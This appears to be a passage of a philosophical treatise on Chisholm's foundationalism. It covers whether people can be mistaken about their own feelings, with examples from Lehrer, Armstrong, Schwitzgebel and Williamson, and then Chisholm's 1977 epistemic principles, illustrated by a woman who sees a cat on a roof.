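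BonJour traced the mistake in his dilemma about awareness to the assumption that being aware of a belief means having another state of mind directed at it. When a man consciously believes that Socrates is mortal, he is aware of what he believes and of believing it rather than merely wondering about it. This awareness is part of what makes the belief conscious, not a second thought that might be right or wrong and need its own justification. But because it is awareness of *what* he believes, BonJour thought it gives the man a reason for the further belief that he believes it.

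BonJour applied the same idea to the senses. When John looks at the tie under the electric light, awareness of its colour is part of the experience, before he describes it. He can then compare the description "it looks green" with the experience and see that it fits. Reviewing Haack's work in 1997, BonJour noted her requirement that a believer be aware of whatever justifies a belief, and he meant his new account to satisfy it. The account also returned epistemology to Descartes's starting point, as does BonJour's later textbook, *Epistemology*.

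This account answers the first half of the 1978 dilemma, since awareness that is part of an experience is not a claim and so needs no justification. It answers the second half only if John can compare an experience with a description without already judging what the experience is like. Sellars would have said that he cannot, because to see that "looks green" fits, he must bring his experience under the concept of green. BonJour agreed that John needs the concept to form the belief, but thought the colour John is aware of is there to be compared with the concept whether or not John has that concept. He allowed that John could misdescribe the colour if he were careless or the pattern on the tie were complicated, so the beliefs BonJour now counted as basic could be mistaken.

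## The itch and the cold morning: can we be wrong about our own feelings?

BonJour came to accept basic beliefs that could be mistaken. Chisholm gave his basic propositions the highest grade on his scale, which is naturally read as a claim that nobody can be wrong about how they feel. Critics of that claim have looked for counterexamples, such as a patient who mistakes an itch for a pain or an angry man who denies being angry. How strongly these cases count against Chisholm depends on exactly what he claimed.

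### Infallible, incorrigible, indubitable, certain

Suppose a woman believes that she feels cold. Philosophers have credited beliefs like hers with several different advantages, often in the same sentence. Alston (1971), in *Varieties of Privileged Access*, collected passages from Descartes, Hume and more recent writers, and separated the advantages. Three of them matter here, along with Chisholm's own:

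- Her belief is *infallible* if nobody could have a belief of that kind about themselves and be wrong.
- It is *incorrigible* if nobody else could show that she is wrong. A. J. Ayer thought that people may be mistaken about their own thoughts and feelings, but that their word is still "sovereign".
- It is *indubitable* if nobody could have any grounds for doubting it. Being unable to doubt something is different, and is no advantage. Small children often cannot imagine that their parents are wrong.
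- It is *certain*, in Chisholm's sense, if it has the top grade on his scale.

Some philosophers use the words differently. Frank Jackson and the American epistemologist Keith Lehrer, for example, call a belief "incorrigible" when Alston would call it infallible.

A belief can be infallible without being certain. If a man makes several mistakes in a calculation but happens to arrive at a theorem, his belief could not have been false, because theorems are necessarily true. Yet he has hardly any reason to hold it. A belief can apparently also be certain without being infallible, because Chisholm treats certainty as comparative. The most reasonable proposition for someone to accept may still be open to some possible doubt, just as the tallest person in a village may not be very tall.

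Chisholm needs only certainty. On his 1977 definition, a self-presenting proposition is one whose truth guarantees that it is evident. Alston calls this kind of guarantee "truth-sufficiency" and finds it in Ayer and Sydney Shoemaker. The guarantee covers the woman if she does feel cold. If she wrongly believes that she feels cold, the proposition is false, so it is not self-presenting for her and the guarantee does not apply. Self-presenting propositions are always true only because Chisholm defined them that way, as he did axioms. He does not need her belief to be incorrigible either, because a friend's evidence against it would not change the fact that she feels cold.

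In his 1982 account, Chisholm adds that anyone who has a self-presenting property and considers whether they have it will recognize that they do. This rules out one kind of ignorance, but a person might still falsely believe that they have such a property.

### The doctor and the itch

Chen (2008), answering a question from the public, gives the usual reason for finding it odd that someone could wrongly believe they feel pain. I can believe that I see a cat when there is no cat, but pains, unlike cats, seem to depend on the mind. That is a reason to think that pains exist only when someone feels them, but it does not show that people always describe their feelings correctly.

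Lehrer argued that we can be wrong about our own feelings. In one of his examples, described in Mattey's *The Foundation Theory* (2002), a man believes that he is in pain because a scientific or religious authority tells him so, and the authority is lying. Lehrer argued that whatever people can come to believe by attending to their feelings, they can also come to believe by inference, and an inference can start from a false premise.

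A foundationalist can reply, as Mattey suggests, that a belief about pain is basic only if the person holds it because of how they feel. This man consulted an authority instead. Lehrer's other example is harder to answer. A patient feels an itch, but his doctor convinces him that it is a pain and not an itch. Lehrer found this belief odd, but denied that the patient must be misusing the word "pain".

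The doctor's story could be believable, since physiologists long thought that itching was a weak form of pain. A patient who accepts that theory may think that he itches and that his itch is also a pain. If the theory is wrong, he has a false belief about his present feeling, but he has still noticed the itch, so his mistake doesn't count against Chisholm's view. Lehrer's patient, however, denies that he itches. If he has considered whether he itches, then itching is not a self-presenting property on the 1982 account.

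The 1977 account is consistent with this example, but its implication is less plausible when the itch is faint. On that account, it is evident to the patient that he itches although he does not believe it, so he has rejected something that it was more reasonable for him to accept. That sounds right if the itch is fierce. But even if the itch is a faint tingle and the doctor has never been wrong about him before, Chisholm has to say that no doctor, however good, could make it less than evident to the patient that he itches.

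Alston would have preferred a different guarantee, which he called "self-warrant", on which any belief about one's own present mental states is justified simply because one holds it. One advantage is that others can find out what someone believes much more easily than whether the belief is true. But unlike Chisholm's guarantee, self-warrant would automatically justify the patient's false belief that he is in pain.

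Don Locke proposed a case in which the mistake lasts only a moment. During an initiation, a blindfolded man is told that he is about to be branded. He can hear and smell the red-hot poker. Somebody presses ice against his stomach instead, and he screams. If he died of fright immediately, Locke thought, he would die believing that he felt intense heat when he felt only cold.

Jackson (1973), in *Is there a good argument against the incorrigibility thesis?*, answered that the ice might really have caused a sensation of heat. If it did not, the man still believed that a poker was touching him and that pokers burn. These beliefs imply that he felt burning heat, but people do not believe everything their beliefs imply, so he may not have believed that he felt it. The general point about belief is true, but applying it here seems strained. According to Alston, a person believes something if they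 would tend to say it when asked, provided they understood the question and meant to be sincere. The man on the floor would surely have said that it was burning him.

Even so, the victim is no counterexample to Chisholm's 1982 account. He felt cold, but had no time to consider whether he did.

### Armstrong's scanner

In 1963, Armstrong gave a general argument that we can be mistaken about our own feelings. He argued that being in pain is distinct from being aware of it, and he took from Hume the principle that if two things are distinct, we can always conceive of one without the other. He concluded that someone could believe they are in pain when they are not.

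In *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968), David Armstrong defended the view that we can be wrong about our own feelings. He compared the mind with a machine that scans its own internal states. The scanning part must be distinct from what it scans, so it could register a state that isn't there, and he saw no reason why a mind should be different.

Jackson replied that two things can be distinct even though one requires the other. A husband and his wife are different people, but nobody can be a husband without having a wife. A thing's colour and size are different properties, but anything coloured takes up some space. So even if the belief and the pain are distinct, it may be impossible to believe you are in pain without being in pain.

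This defeats Armstrong's argument as a proof, but it does not show that he was wrong. A man who is a husband could have existed without his wife, but then he would not have been a husband. Similarly, a brain state that is now a belief about pain could presumably have occurred without the pain. Armstrong and his opponents disagree about the crucial point, whether that state would then still have been the belief that one is in pain.

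Others imagined a test with a brain scanner. Suppose neuroscientists find that people are in one brain state whenever they believe they are in pain, and in another whenever they are in pain. One day a scan shows a woman's brain in the first state but not the second, which is strong evidence that she wrongly believes she is in pain. Jackson answered that there can be strong evidence against a necessary truth. For example, a mathematician who has never made a mistake might announce that one statement is a theorem and another is not, when in fact the second follows from the first.

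The reply defends infallibility but not the other claims. If such a reading is evidence that the woman is not in pain, it gives people grounds for doubting her belief, whether or not the belief could have been false. Her belief could also lose its certainty, because it might no longer be the most reasonable thing for her to accept. Chisholm could reasonably say that someone with a blinding headache should conclude that the machine is broken. It is less clear what she should conclude if she was unsure whether she felt a slight pain or a slight pressure when she looked at the screen.

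Richard Rorty drew a different conclusion from the possibility of such machines. He counted a belief as incorrigible if there is no accepted procedure for showing that it is mistaken (Tortoreto 2024, *Privileged Accessibility as Incorrigibility*). He applied this only to thoughts and sensations, not to longer-lasting states such as beliefs and desires, which Chisholm had included. On Rorty's definition, incorrigibility depends on which tests people accept. If people began to trust the scanner over the patient, nobody's beliefs about their own sensations would be incorrigible any more.

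Kurt Baier argued in 1962 that anyone who thinks the mind is material must accept that people can be wrong about their pains, and many materialists, including Armstrong, agreed. In *What Certainty Teaches*, Tomas Bogardus uses this connection to argue against materialism. He is certain that he is not in fierce pain right now. If he were a brain, his awareness of this might be a series of causes and effects, and any such series can go wrong, so he could not be certain. He concludes that he is not a brain.

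The argument depends on a stronger notion of certainty than Chisholm's. A process could go wrong without the person having anything more reasonable to believe. No one knows in detail how the process works, either. Alston pointed out in 1971 that we know almost nothing about what causes our beliefs about our own states of mind, so we cannot tell how many steps lie between a feeling and a belief about it.

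### Schwitzgebel on the stream of experience

These examples use imaginary doctors and machines, but Schwitzgebel (2007), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, argues that people are often badly wrong about their present experience in ordinary life, even when they are calm and attentive. *Introspection* is the process, whatever it turns out to be, by which we normally judge what our own experience is like.

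In one of his examples, his wife tells him he seems angry about having to do the dishes again. He sincerely looks for anger and finds none. He thinks he is usually wrong on such occasions, and that she reads his face better than he introspects. Alston had described a more dramatic case, in which a mother keeps her daughter at home to stop her from becoming a rival but sincerely believes she only wants to protect her.

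These examples are awkward for Chisholm because he counted hoping, loving and hating as self-presenting states. If the mother considers whether she wants to hold her daughter back and honestly concludes that she does not, her desire to do so is not self-presenting on his 1982 account.

Schwitzgebel's main example concerns sight. When he asks people how much of a scene appears clear at any moment, most say a fairly wide area. But people see fine detail only in a small central region, one or two degrees across, about the width of a thumbnail at arm's length. Anyone can check this by holding a playing card off to one side and moving it slowly inwards while looking straight ahead. Most people are surprised at how close to the centre the card must be before they can tell a jack from a queen.

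He grants that this test measures what people can see, not what their experience is like. So he asks them to attend to the edges of their visual experience while their eyes move normally. Most who try this conclude that the clear area is tiny and that they were wrong before. He thinks they were wrong because they looked directly at each thing as they asked themselves whether it was clear. If they were right the first time, they are wrong now, so either way they have made a large mistake about their current experience.

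He also reports that in 2002 a group of professional philosophers of mind spent a week of a summer seminar on whether thinking has a feel of its own, beyond the mental pictures, silent words and emotions that come with it. At the end, 17 of them thought it does and 8 thought it does not, though they had all been able to examine their own conscious thoughts throughout the week. Unless people's minds differ enormously, some of these philosophers were wrong about something they experience constantly.

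Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020) ran a more controlled test in *The Limits of Color Awareness during Active, Real-World Vision*. People wearing virtual-reality headsets looked freely around real scenes while the equipment tracked their eyes. Without telling them, the researchers removed the colour from everything except the area around where each person was looking. In the most extreme version, less than 5 per cent of the display was in colour, and almost a third of the people did not notice. In a second experiment, people still missed large grey areas when they deliberately attended to the edges of the scene.

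The experiment shows that people are often wrong about how much colour is in front of them, but it doesn't show whether they were wrong about their experience. The edges may have looked grey without their noticing, or their brains may have filled in the colour, in which case they were right that everything looked coloured.

Schwitzgebel's evidence also comes mostly from informal demonstrations and conversations. His questions are about general features of experience, such as how wide the clear area of vision is, whereas Chisholm limited his reports of appearance to simple characteristics after the problem of counting a hen's speckles. Schwitzgebel accepts that it is hard to go wrong about a vivid pain or the colour of a bright red object seen in good light.

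But Schwitzgebel adds that it is equally hard to go wrong about having a piece of paper in one's hands. A sceptic may say that I could be dreaming about the paper. Schwitzgebel answers that people believe absurd things in dreams, so a dreamer might also judge that she is having an experience of red when she isn't. If he is right, our safest beliefs about experience are no safer than our safest beliefs about physical objects, and there is no longer an obvious reason to treat beliefs about experience as the support for beliefs about objects.

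He also grants that some thoughts cannot be false. Anyone who thinks "I am thinking" is right. But this kind of infallibility does not depend on any special ability to observe one's own mind, since anyone who says "I am speaking" aloud is right too.

*On the Unreliability of Introspection*, a commentary on the book that Schwitzgebel developed from this work, accepts that introspection is unreliable but denies that this does much damage to a philosophy that starts from the mind. A foundationalist can make a similar distinction between having a justification and using it well. A juror can have all the evidence needed for the right verdict and still reach the wrong one. On Chisholm's 1977 account, a man's anger could likewise make it evident to him that he is angry even if he looks for it carelessly and misses it, but the 1982 account does not allow this.

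### Williamson's cold morning

Armstrong thought it strange that I could be mistaken about whether I was in pain a fraction of a second ago but not about whether I am in pain now. Jackson had also replied that a fraction of a second can make this sort of difference. It is logically impossible for a table to be both brown and not brown now, but a table that is brown now could without contradiction have been another colour a millionth of a second ago.

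Timothy Williamson also used tiny intervals of time in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), but he combined them with a claim about knowledge. He called a condition *luminous* if, whenever it obtains, a person is in a position to know that it does. Roughly, a person is in a position to know something if they will know it when they consider the question. Many philosophers had thought that feelings are luminous.

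Imagine a woman who feels freezing cold at six in the morning, warms up very slowly, and feels hot at noon. All morning she attends carefully to how cold or hot she feels, so she knows whatever she is in a position to know about it. Divide the morning into milliseconds, of which there are 21.6 million. Williamson's argument has three premises:

1. She feels cold at six o'clock.
2. If she feels cold at a given millisecond, she knows at that millisecond that she feels cold.
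3. If she knows at a given millisecond that she feels cold, she feels cold at the next millisecond.

By the first premise, she feels cold at six, and by the second, she knows it. By the third, she therefore still feels cold one millisecond later. After 21.6 million rounds of these last two steps, we reach the conclusion that she feels cold at noon. But at noon she feels hot, so one of the premises is false.

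The first premise is part of the story. The second says that feeling cold is luminous. Williamson defended the third, a *margin for error*, as follows. If she knows that she feels cold, she must be fairly confident of it. A millisecond later she has changed too little to notice, so she is almost as confident as before. If she no longer feels cold by then, her confidence is misplaced. Her earlier belief was true, but it rested on almost exactly the same confidence, and Williamson thought that a belief so close to error is not reliable enough to be knowledge. He concluded that the second premise is false, and that at some point in the morning she feels cold but is not in a position to know it.

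Williamson's argument resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which removing a single grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else. But Williamson did not make the corresponding assumption, that if she feels cold at one millisecond, she feels cold at the next. Suppose we stipulate an exact point at which feelings stop counting as "cold." The assumption is then false there, but the margin for error remains plausible, because making the word more precise does not make her any better at telling how she feels.

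### Does the argument reach Chisholm?

Chisholm defines "self-presenting" in terms of what is evident, whereas Williamson's argument is about what people know. An evident proposition can be false, so a proposition can be evident at one moment even if the corresponding proposition about a millisecond later is false. To apply the argument to Chisholm, we have to add his definition of knowledge.

Alston reports that, on Chisholm's 1977 definition, someone knows a true proposition if they accept it and it is certain, and no further test is needed to rule out being right by luck. Chisholm also counted self-presenting propositions as certain. So if feeling cold is self-presenting, the woman knows that she feels cold whenever she feels cold and believes that she does.

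Now consider the last millisecond at which she feels cold. By Williamson's premise she cannot know it then, since she does not feel cold a millisecond later. The table shows what each version of Chisholm's account implies about that moment:

| Version | What it implies if feeling cold is self-presenting | Does it conflict with the margin for error? |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | It is evident to her that she feels cold, whether or not she believes it | Yes, if she believes it |
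| 1982 | She believes it, because she is considering the question, and it is certain for her | Yes |
| 1989 | It is certain for her if she believes it | Yes, if she believes it |

Limiting the 1982 rule to people who consider the question does not help Chisholm, because Williamson's woman considers it all morning. The 1977 and 1989 versions avoid the conflict only if she always stops believing that she feels cold before she stops feeling cold, and Chisholm gives no reason in either version to expect this.

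Chisholm could reject the margin for error. His definition of knowledge does not mention how easily a person might have been wrong, and he would not let a general theory about reliability overrule clear cases of knowledge. But the woman's last cold millisecond is not a clear case. The clear case is dawn, when she is freezing and plainly knows it, and Williamson's argument does not challenge her knowledge then. It conflicts instead with the word "necessarily" in Chisholm's definitions, which requires the connection between a feeling and its being evident to hold without exception, even in borderline cases. Because Chisholm started from particular cases, he had little reason to insist on this.

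### Weatherson, Berker and Srinivasan

Brian Weatherson (2004), in *Luminous Margins*, objected to how Williamson used the idea that knowledge must be safe from error. Safety can require that what she believes, that she feels cold, would still be true if things were slightly different. It can also require that her belief would be true if she still had it. These requirements differ if she could not have the belief without the feeling. When she stops feeling cold, she stops having the belief, so she never comes close to believing something false. Weatherson suggested that feelings may be part of our beliefs about them, in which case the second kind of safety is consistent with luminosity.

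Selim Berker raised a related objection in *Luminosity Regained* (2008). He argued that Williamson must assume that a person's feelings and her beliefs about them can fail to match even when she reflects as well as anyone could. Nobody who thinks that feelings are luminous would grant this, so Williamson's conclusion about knowledge depends on an equally disputed claim about the mind. Armstrong and Jackson had already reached the same disagreement. Weatherson suggested that a state can be the belief that one feels cold only if something else exists, just as a man can be a husband only if he has a spouse.

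In *Are We Luminous?* (2015), Amia Srinivasan defended Williamson by arguing that he does not need to assume that feelings and beliefs are wholly separate. He needs only the empirical claim that our confidence changes gradually. Even if the woman's feeling helps make up her belief, her confidence at the last moment she feels cold will be close to her confidence just afterwards. She will then have slightly lower confidence in something false, so her belief at the last cold moment is not safe. For feelings to be luminous, her confidence would have to follow her feeling exactly, and Srinivasan thought that this does not happen in human beings.

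Srinivasan seems to have the stronger argument about ordinary words such as "cold". As it gets warmer, people hesitate over whether they still feel cold, and it would be remarkable if they began to hesitate exactly when the feeling ended. Feeling and judgment would match perfectly if to feel cold were simply to judge, on reflection, that one feels cold. Chisholm could not say this, for the same reason that he could not accept Dennett's view of how things seem.

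Gertler (2012), in *Renewed Acquaintance*, defends a more limited connection between certain careful judgements about how an experience feels and the experience itself. That would suit Chisholm better, because the feeling exists whether or not anyone judges it. But such judgements face the same difficulty as "I am appeared to in *this* way". To use one later in the day, the woman has to classify the feeling as cold, and she can be wrong about that in borderline cases.

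### Why a basic belief can be mistaken

Foundationalists have usually answered these cases by saying that they do not need infallible beliefs. Alston (1976) gives the classic version of this answer in *Has Foundationalism Been Refuted?*, a reply to two 1974 books, one by Lehrer and one by Frederick Will, that attacked foundationalism mainly by attacking infallible and incorrigible beliefs.

Alston proposed a *minimal foundationalism*, which requires only that every chain of justification ends in a basic belief. The argument that justification must come to a stop supports this requirement but nothing stronger. The belief at the end of a chain has to be justified, but it need not be infallible, incorrigible, indubitable or even true. Alston added that the structure would be of little interest if such beliefs were generally false.

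Will thought that if a belief is to end the demand for justification, no other belief can be a ground for it. No other belief could then count against it, so it would be incorrigible. It should also be infallible, since nobody could correct an error in it. Alston denied the first step. A basic belief doesn't *need* support from other beliefs, but it may have some. A man who believes that Socrates is mortal can be justified in thinking he believes it without his wife's evidence, even though she has some. A person can also lose some basic beliefs, along with whatever depended on them.

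Lehrer mainly argued that justification has to guarantee truth, and that only a belief with a probability of one has that guarantee. Practically nothing outside logic has such a probability, so we would know almost nothing about the world. Yet Lehrer compared this guarantee to a manufacturer's, and a manufacturer can guarantee a washing machine that turns out to be faulty. Alston replied that if a guarantee of truth is like that, any justified belief has one, and if it has to be stronger, foundationalists need not offer it.

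Lehrer had a subtler objection to fallible foundations. If a woman's belief that she feels cold could be mistaken, then she is justified in trusting it only because she believes she is good at judging such things. Her belief then depends on another belief, so it is not basic. Alston answered with a distinction that he later used against Chisholm. In *Two Types of Foundationalism* (1976) he separated *simple* foundationalism, on which people have some basic beliefs, from *iterative* foundationalism, on which they also have a basic belief that those beliefs are basic. The woman needs to know which beliefs deserve trust only to justify the higher-level claim that her belief is justified.

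Alston thought people could even use ordinary evidence to find out whether beliefs about feelings are generally reliable. That evidence would support a theory about basic beliefs, but the basic beliefs would not depend on the theory. Chisholm's version of the argument starts by asking what justifies me in thinking that I *know* something. Alston thought this version assumed, without argument, that such higher claims must rest on foundations that are also claims to know.

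In the same year, Alston said that he saw strong objections to every form of foundationalism, and that a coherence theory, or a theory on which justification varies with context, would probably do better. He wanted critics to attack the most defensible version of foundationalism, and he named Chisholm among its more modest and careful defenders. That description fits Chisholm better than his talk of certainty suggests. In 1980 Alston pointed out that Chisholm's rules about the senses and memory also justify some beliefs without help from other justified beliefs, and that a person could later have good grounds for rejecting those beliefs.

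Audi developed a fallible foundationalism at length in *The Structure of Justification* (1993). His most useful distinction is between *positive* and *negative* dependence. A belief depends positively on whatever justifies it, and negatively on the absence of anything that would remove that justification. Lehrer's patient is justified in believing that he itches because of how he feels. He may lose that justification if an excellent doctor gives him strong reasons to think he is wrong, so it depends negatively on the absence of such reasons. It does not follow that he was relying all along on the belief that no doctor would contradict him.

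This also answers an argument for coherentism. A belief about how things look can lose its justification if it clashes with everything else a person believes, so coherence matters to basic beliefs. But a lack of conflict can be necessary for justification without being its source.

### If the foundations are merely reasonable

The fallible version fits every case so far. The patient with the faint itch may be justified in accepting his doctor's word, the angry husband may be justified in his belief until his wife speaks, and the woman at the border may be justified in believing that she feels cold without knowing it.

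Chisholm's own system would need more repair than this suggests, because his 1977 definition of "evident" depends on the grade above it, "certain". When a woman sees a tree outside her window, Chisholm holds that it is evident to her that there is a tree, and certain to her that she seems to see one.

Suppose someone seems to see a tree, but it is slightly less than certain for her that she does. It is then a little less reasonable for her to accept this than to accept that 7 and 5 are 12. A proposition is evident for her only if every proposition more reasonable than it is certain. It is more reasonable for her to accept that she seems to see a tree than that there is a tree, but the first is not certain. So it is not evident to her that there is a tree, and by Chisholm's definition she does not know it. If all propositions about how things seem to us fell even slightly short of certainty,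 we would lose nearly all our knowledge of the world around us.

Since Chisholm assumed that we have this knowledge, he would have to change the definition. His 1989 scale, which has another grade between "evident" and "certain", allows a proposition to be more reasonable than an evident one without being certain. He could also say that "I seem to see a tree" is no more reasonable than "there is a tree", as Schwitzgebel's comparison with the paper in one's hands suggests. But then he would lose his reason for thinking that reports of appearance come first.

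The most serious problem with the fallible version for Chisholm is probably that it weakens his reason for tracing justification back to beliefs about our own minds. He held that the man with the key could not properly stop at "there lies a key" and had to go back to "I think that I see a key". If basic beliefs have to be certain, the reason for going back that far is obvious, since the man is much more likely to be wrong about the key than about what he thinks. But if they need only be justified without help from other beliefs, the belief that there lies a key may already be basic.

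## "There is a cat on the roof": how basic propositions support the rest

A woman looks out of her window and says that there is a cat on the roof. She can also report that she seems to see one, and on Chisholm's account this second report is basic. But a theory limited to people's own minds and a few truths of reason would leave out most of what they know, which is about things like cats and roofs. Chisholm therefore had to explain how propositions like "There is a cat on the roof," which he called *indirectly evident*, become evident.

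### From appearances to things

The woman cannot deduce that there is a cat from the fact that she seems to see one, because people sometimes dream or hallucinate cats. Descartes tried to close this gap by proving that God exists and would not deceive us, but few philosophers now accept his proofs. Locke sought only probability. He thought our ideas resemble the things that cause them and are therefore good evidence for those things. George Berkeley replied that nobody could check the resemblance, since on Locke's theory we can examine only the ideas. Ordinary induction has the same problem. People learned that smoke is a sign of fire by observing both, but nobody has observed a cat except through how it looks, sounds or feels.

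Berkeley's solution was *phenomenalism*, the view that statements about physical objects are really statements about actual and possible experiences. Chisholm's teacher C. I. Lewis defended a version that left physical objects in the world. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis held that "there is a doorknob" entails an unlimited number of predictions about experience. For example, if I seem to reach out in a certain way, I will have the sensation of grasping something doorknob-shaped. If enough of these predictions come true, I have good inductive evidence for the doorknob.

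Chisholm argued in 1948 that such predictions do not follow. If "this is red" entailed "redness will appear", no further information could undo the entailment. But suppose we add that the thing is under blue lamps, and that red things do not look red under blue lamps. The thing can still be red, and it now follows that redness will *not* appear. So "this is red" does not entail the prediction by itself, but only together with statements about the lighting and the observer, and those statements are also about the physical world.

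Lewis replied that he had predicted only what would appear "in all probability". A red appearance can be probable given that a thing is red, and improbable given that it is also under blue lamps. This avoids the contradiction, but whether red things probably look red still depends on which lamps people use. If everyone lived under blue lamps, red things would still be red but would rarely look red. Lewis therefore still needs a fact about the physical world to infer the red appearance from the red thing.

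### Nine principles

Chisholm concluded that the theory of knowledge needs rules of evidence of its own. Besides his usual assumption that we do have knowledge, he assumed that we can find out what justifies us when we know something, and that general principles cover these cases. His model was Carneades, a sceptic who led Plato's Academy in the second century BC. Carneades thought that nobody knows there is a cat, but that seeming to perceive one tends to make it acceptable that there is. He held that perceptions which agree are more reasonable than those which do not, and that those which also survive close scrutiny are more reasonable still. Chisholm kept this approach without the scepticism. In 1977 he stated nine principles, given here in plain words:

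| Principle | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (A) | The person is in a self-presenting state | It is evident to her that she is in it |
| (B) | She believes, without ground for doubt, that she perceives something to be F | It is beyond reasonable doubt for her that she does |
| (C) | As in (B), where F is a sensible characteristic | It is evident to her that she does |
| (D) | She believes, without ground for doubt, that she remembers perceiving something to be F | It is acceptable for her that she does |
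| (E) | As in (D), where F is a sensible characteristic | It is beyond reasonable doubt for her that she does |
| (F) | She believes, without ground for doubt, that she remembers being in a self-presenting state | It is beyond reasonable doubt for her that she does |
| (G) | Everything acceptable to her, taken together, tends to confirm a proposition | The proposition has some presumption in its favour |
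| (H) | Several propositions are concurrent, and each has some presumption in its favour | Each of them is beyond reasonable doubt for her |
| (I) | She believes, without ground for doubt, that she perceives something to be F, and "there is something F" belongs to a concurrent set whose members are all beyond reasonable doubt | It is evident to her that she perceives something to be F |

For Chisholm, nobody can perceive a cat that is not there, or remember perceiving one that was never there. But people can *believe* that they perceive a cat when they do not, so (B) does not assume what it is meant to explain. Sensible characteristics are those that belong to the senses, such as colours, shapes, sounds, tastes and movement. They receive a higher grade in (C) because it is easier to mistake some other animal for a cat than to mistake some other colour for red. Memory receives lower grades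 than perception because someone relying on the memory of a perception can make a mistake both in perceiving and in remembering.

One proposition *tends to confirm* another if, for anyone whose only evidence was the first, the second would have some presumption in its favour. Further evidence can cancel this support. A set of propositions is *concurrent* if each member is logically independent of the others taken together and the others tend to confirm it.

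Chisholm's example has four propositions:

1. A cat is on the roof today.
2. One was there yesterday.
3. One was also there two days ago.
4. Almost every day, the roof has a cat on it.

The woman believes that she perceives the cat today, so by (B) the first proposition is beyond reasonable doubt for her. Being a cat is not a sensible characteristic, so (C) does not apply. She believes that she remembers the other two occasions, so by (D) the second and third propositions are acceptable. No one can perceive or remember at a glance that something happens "almost every day", but the first three propositions tend to confirm the fourth, so by (G) it has some presumption in its favour, provided that nothing else she accepts counts against it.

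The four propositions are also concurrent. If there is a cat almost every day, and there was one on the last two days, there is probably one today, and the same kind of reasoning supports each of the others. The word "almost" is essential because if the fourth proposition said that there is a cat every day, it would entail the other three, and they would no longer be logically independent of it. By (H), all four propositions are beyond reasonable doubt. By (I), it is evident to the woman that she perceives a cat on the roof today.

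Nothing raises the other three any further, because (I) covers only what a person believes she is now perceiving. So on these principles the woman can know that there is a cat on the roof but not that there was one yesterday. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same gap in the 1966 version, and Chisholm admitted that the principles were only a rough outline. A visitor who has never seen this roof before has no memories of it, but she may believe that the thing on the roof is furry, has a tail and is miaowing, and these propositions can also support one another.

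### The sheep, the yellow light and the clause about doubt

The 1966 principles were simpler. Under the old version of (B), if a person believes that he perceives something to be F, it is reasonable for him to think that he does. Suppose a man seems to see a sheep in a field, but knows that there are no sheep in the area and that many of the local dogs look like sheep. Under the old principle it is reasonable for him to think that he sees a sheep, but he plainly ought to think that it is a dog.

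Herbert Heidelberger made this kind of objection in *Chisholm's epistemic principles* (1969). In his example, a man believes that he perceives an object to be yellow. He knows that a yellow light is shining on it and remembers seeing a moment ago, in ordinary light, that it was white, so it is not reasonable for him to think that the object is yellow. Heidelberger's general point was that evidence can support a conclusion on its own but fail to support it when combined with other things the person knows. The objection also applies to beliefs about sensible characteristics, since yellow is one of them.

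Chisholm had partly seen the difficulty. Shortly after stating the 1966 version of (C), he compared it to a moral obligation that something more important can override. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who has taken a drug he knows causes hallucinations and now believes he perceives a unicorn. In 1977 Chisholm replaced the comparison with the clause "without ground for doubt", which a person fails to meet if anything acceptable to him tends to confirm that he is wrong. In the sheep example, what the man knows about the local dogs tends to confirm that he does not see a sheep, so (B) no longer applies to him.

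As worded, however, the clause rules out too much. The woman at the window surely accepts that most roofs have no cat on them. If that were all her evidence, it would be more reasonable for her to think that she is not seeing a cat on a roof than to think that she is. So by Chisholm's definition she has a ground for doubt, and (B) does not apply to her either. The same would be true of anyone who saw something unusual. Chisholm could repair the clause by asking whether *everything* acceptable to her, taken together, tends to confirm that she is wrong, as he does in (G). She would then have a ground for doubt only if the rarity of cats on roofs outweighed the fact that she seems to see one.

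The clause also changed the kind of theory Chisholm had. Plantinga observes in *Post-Classical Chisholmian Internalism* that in 1966 the conditions in the principles were all self-presenting states, such as believing that one perceives a cat. Having no ground for doubt is not self-presenting, because it depends on logical relations among many propositions. Chisholm later said a person can still discover by reflection whether such conditions hold.

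### Alston: evidence that never moves

Chisholm introduced the 1977 principles by describing how one proposition can justify another. A doctor may be justified in thinking that a patient has a certain disorder because it is evident to the doctor that the patient has certain symptoms. This justification relies on a rule by which one evident proposition makes another evident. Someone who follows such rules back far enough reaches what is directly evident.

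Alston pointed out in 1980 that none of the principles from (B) to (I) is a rule of this kind. Only (G) leads in a single direction from some propositions to a further one, and it confers no more than a presumption. (G) also does not have to start from directly evident propositions.

Chisholm might answer that (B) begins with the woman's belief that she perceives a cat, and that it is directly evident to her that she has this belief. Alston rejected this answer for two reasons. First, the belief is not enough by itself. She must also have no ground for doubt, and this can be true without being evident to her. Second, and more importantly, (B) requires only that she *have* the belief, not that it be evident to her that she has it. The principles could all be true even if nothing were directly evident to anybody.

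So a belief that satisfies (B) gets its grade without help from any other justified proposition. Alston concluded that Chisholm's foundations include beliefs about cats and red things, whether present or remembered, as well as reports of a person's own states of mind. He considered this a modest foundationalism, not the kind Chisholm had presented. Alston traced the mismatch to the phrase "directly evident", which Chisholm sometimes used for whatever is evident without help from other evident propositions, and sometimes only for what is evident because it is true.

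The mismatch creates a serious problem for Chisholm's definition of knowledge. In one of his well-known examples, a man mistakes a dog for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There happens to be one, out of sight behind a hill. His belief is true and may be evident to him, but he does not know that there is a sheep in the field. To solve this, Chisholm traced the belief back to its *basis*, a self-presenting proposition that necessarily makes it evident. The man's basis also makes evident to him the false proposition that the animal he is looking at is a sheep, so Chisholm calls his evidence defective. Roughly, a person knows a proposition that is less than certain only if it has a basis that is not also the basis of anything false.

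On this definition, every item of knowledge about the world outside the mind needs a basis. Chisholm's principles do not supply any, which Alston called "a crippling defect". The clause about doubt adds to the problem. "I believe that I perceive something red" can be the basis of "I perceive something red" only if it makes the latter evident in every possible case. Chisholm added the clause because it does not do so when the person has a ground for doubt. By his own definition, then, the woman does not know that there is a cat on the roof, although (I) makes it evident to her.

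One reply is that Chisholm never meant more than a partial dependence. In "The Myth of the Given", Chisholm (1964) said that whatever we know is justified *in part* by some statement that justifies itself. Richard Foley counts Chisholm as a foundationalist on similar grounds, because the conditions in Chisholm's principles for perception and memory include self-presenting states. They do include such states, so a person's own mind matters to what she is justified in believing. But this doesn't answer Alston's point, since the state can help to justify her belief about the cat without any proposition *about* the state doing so.

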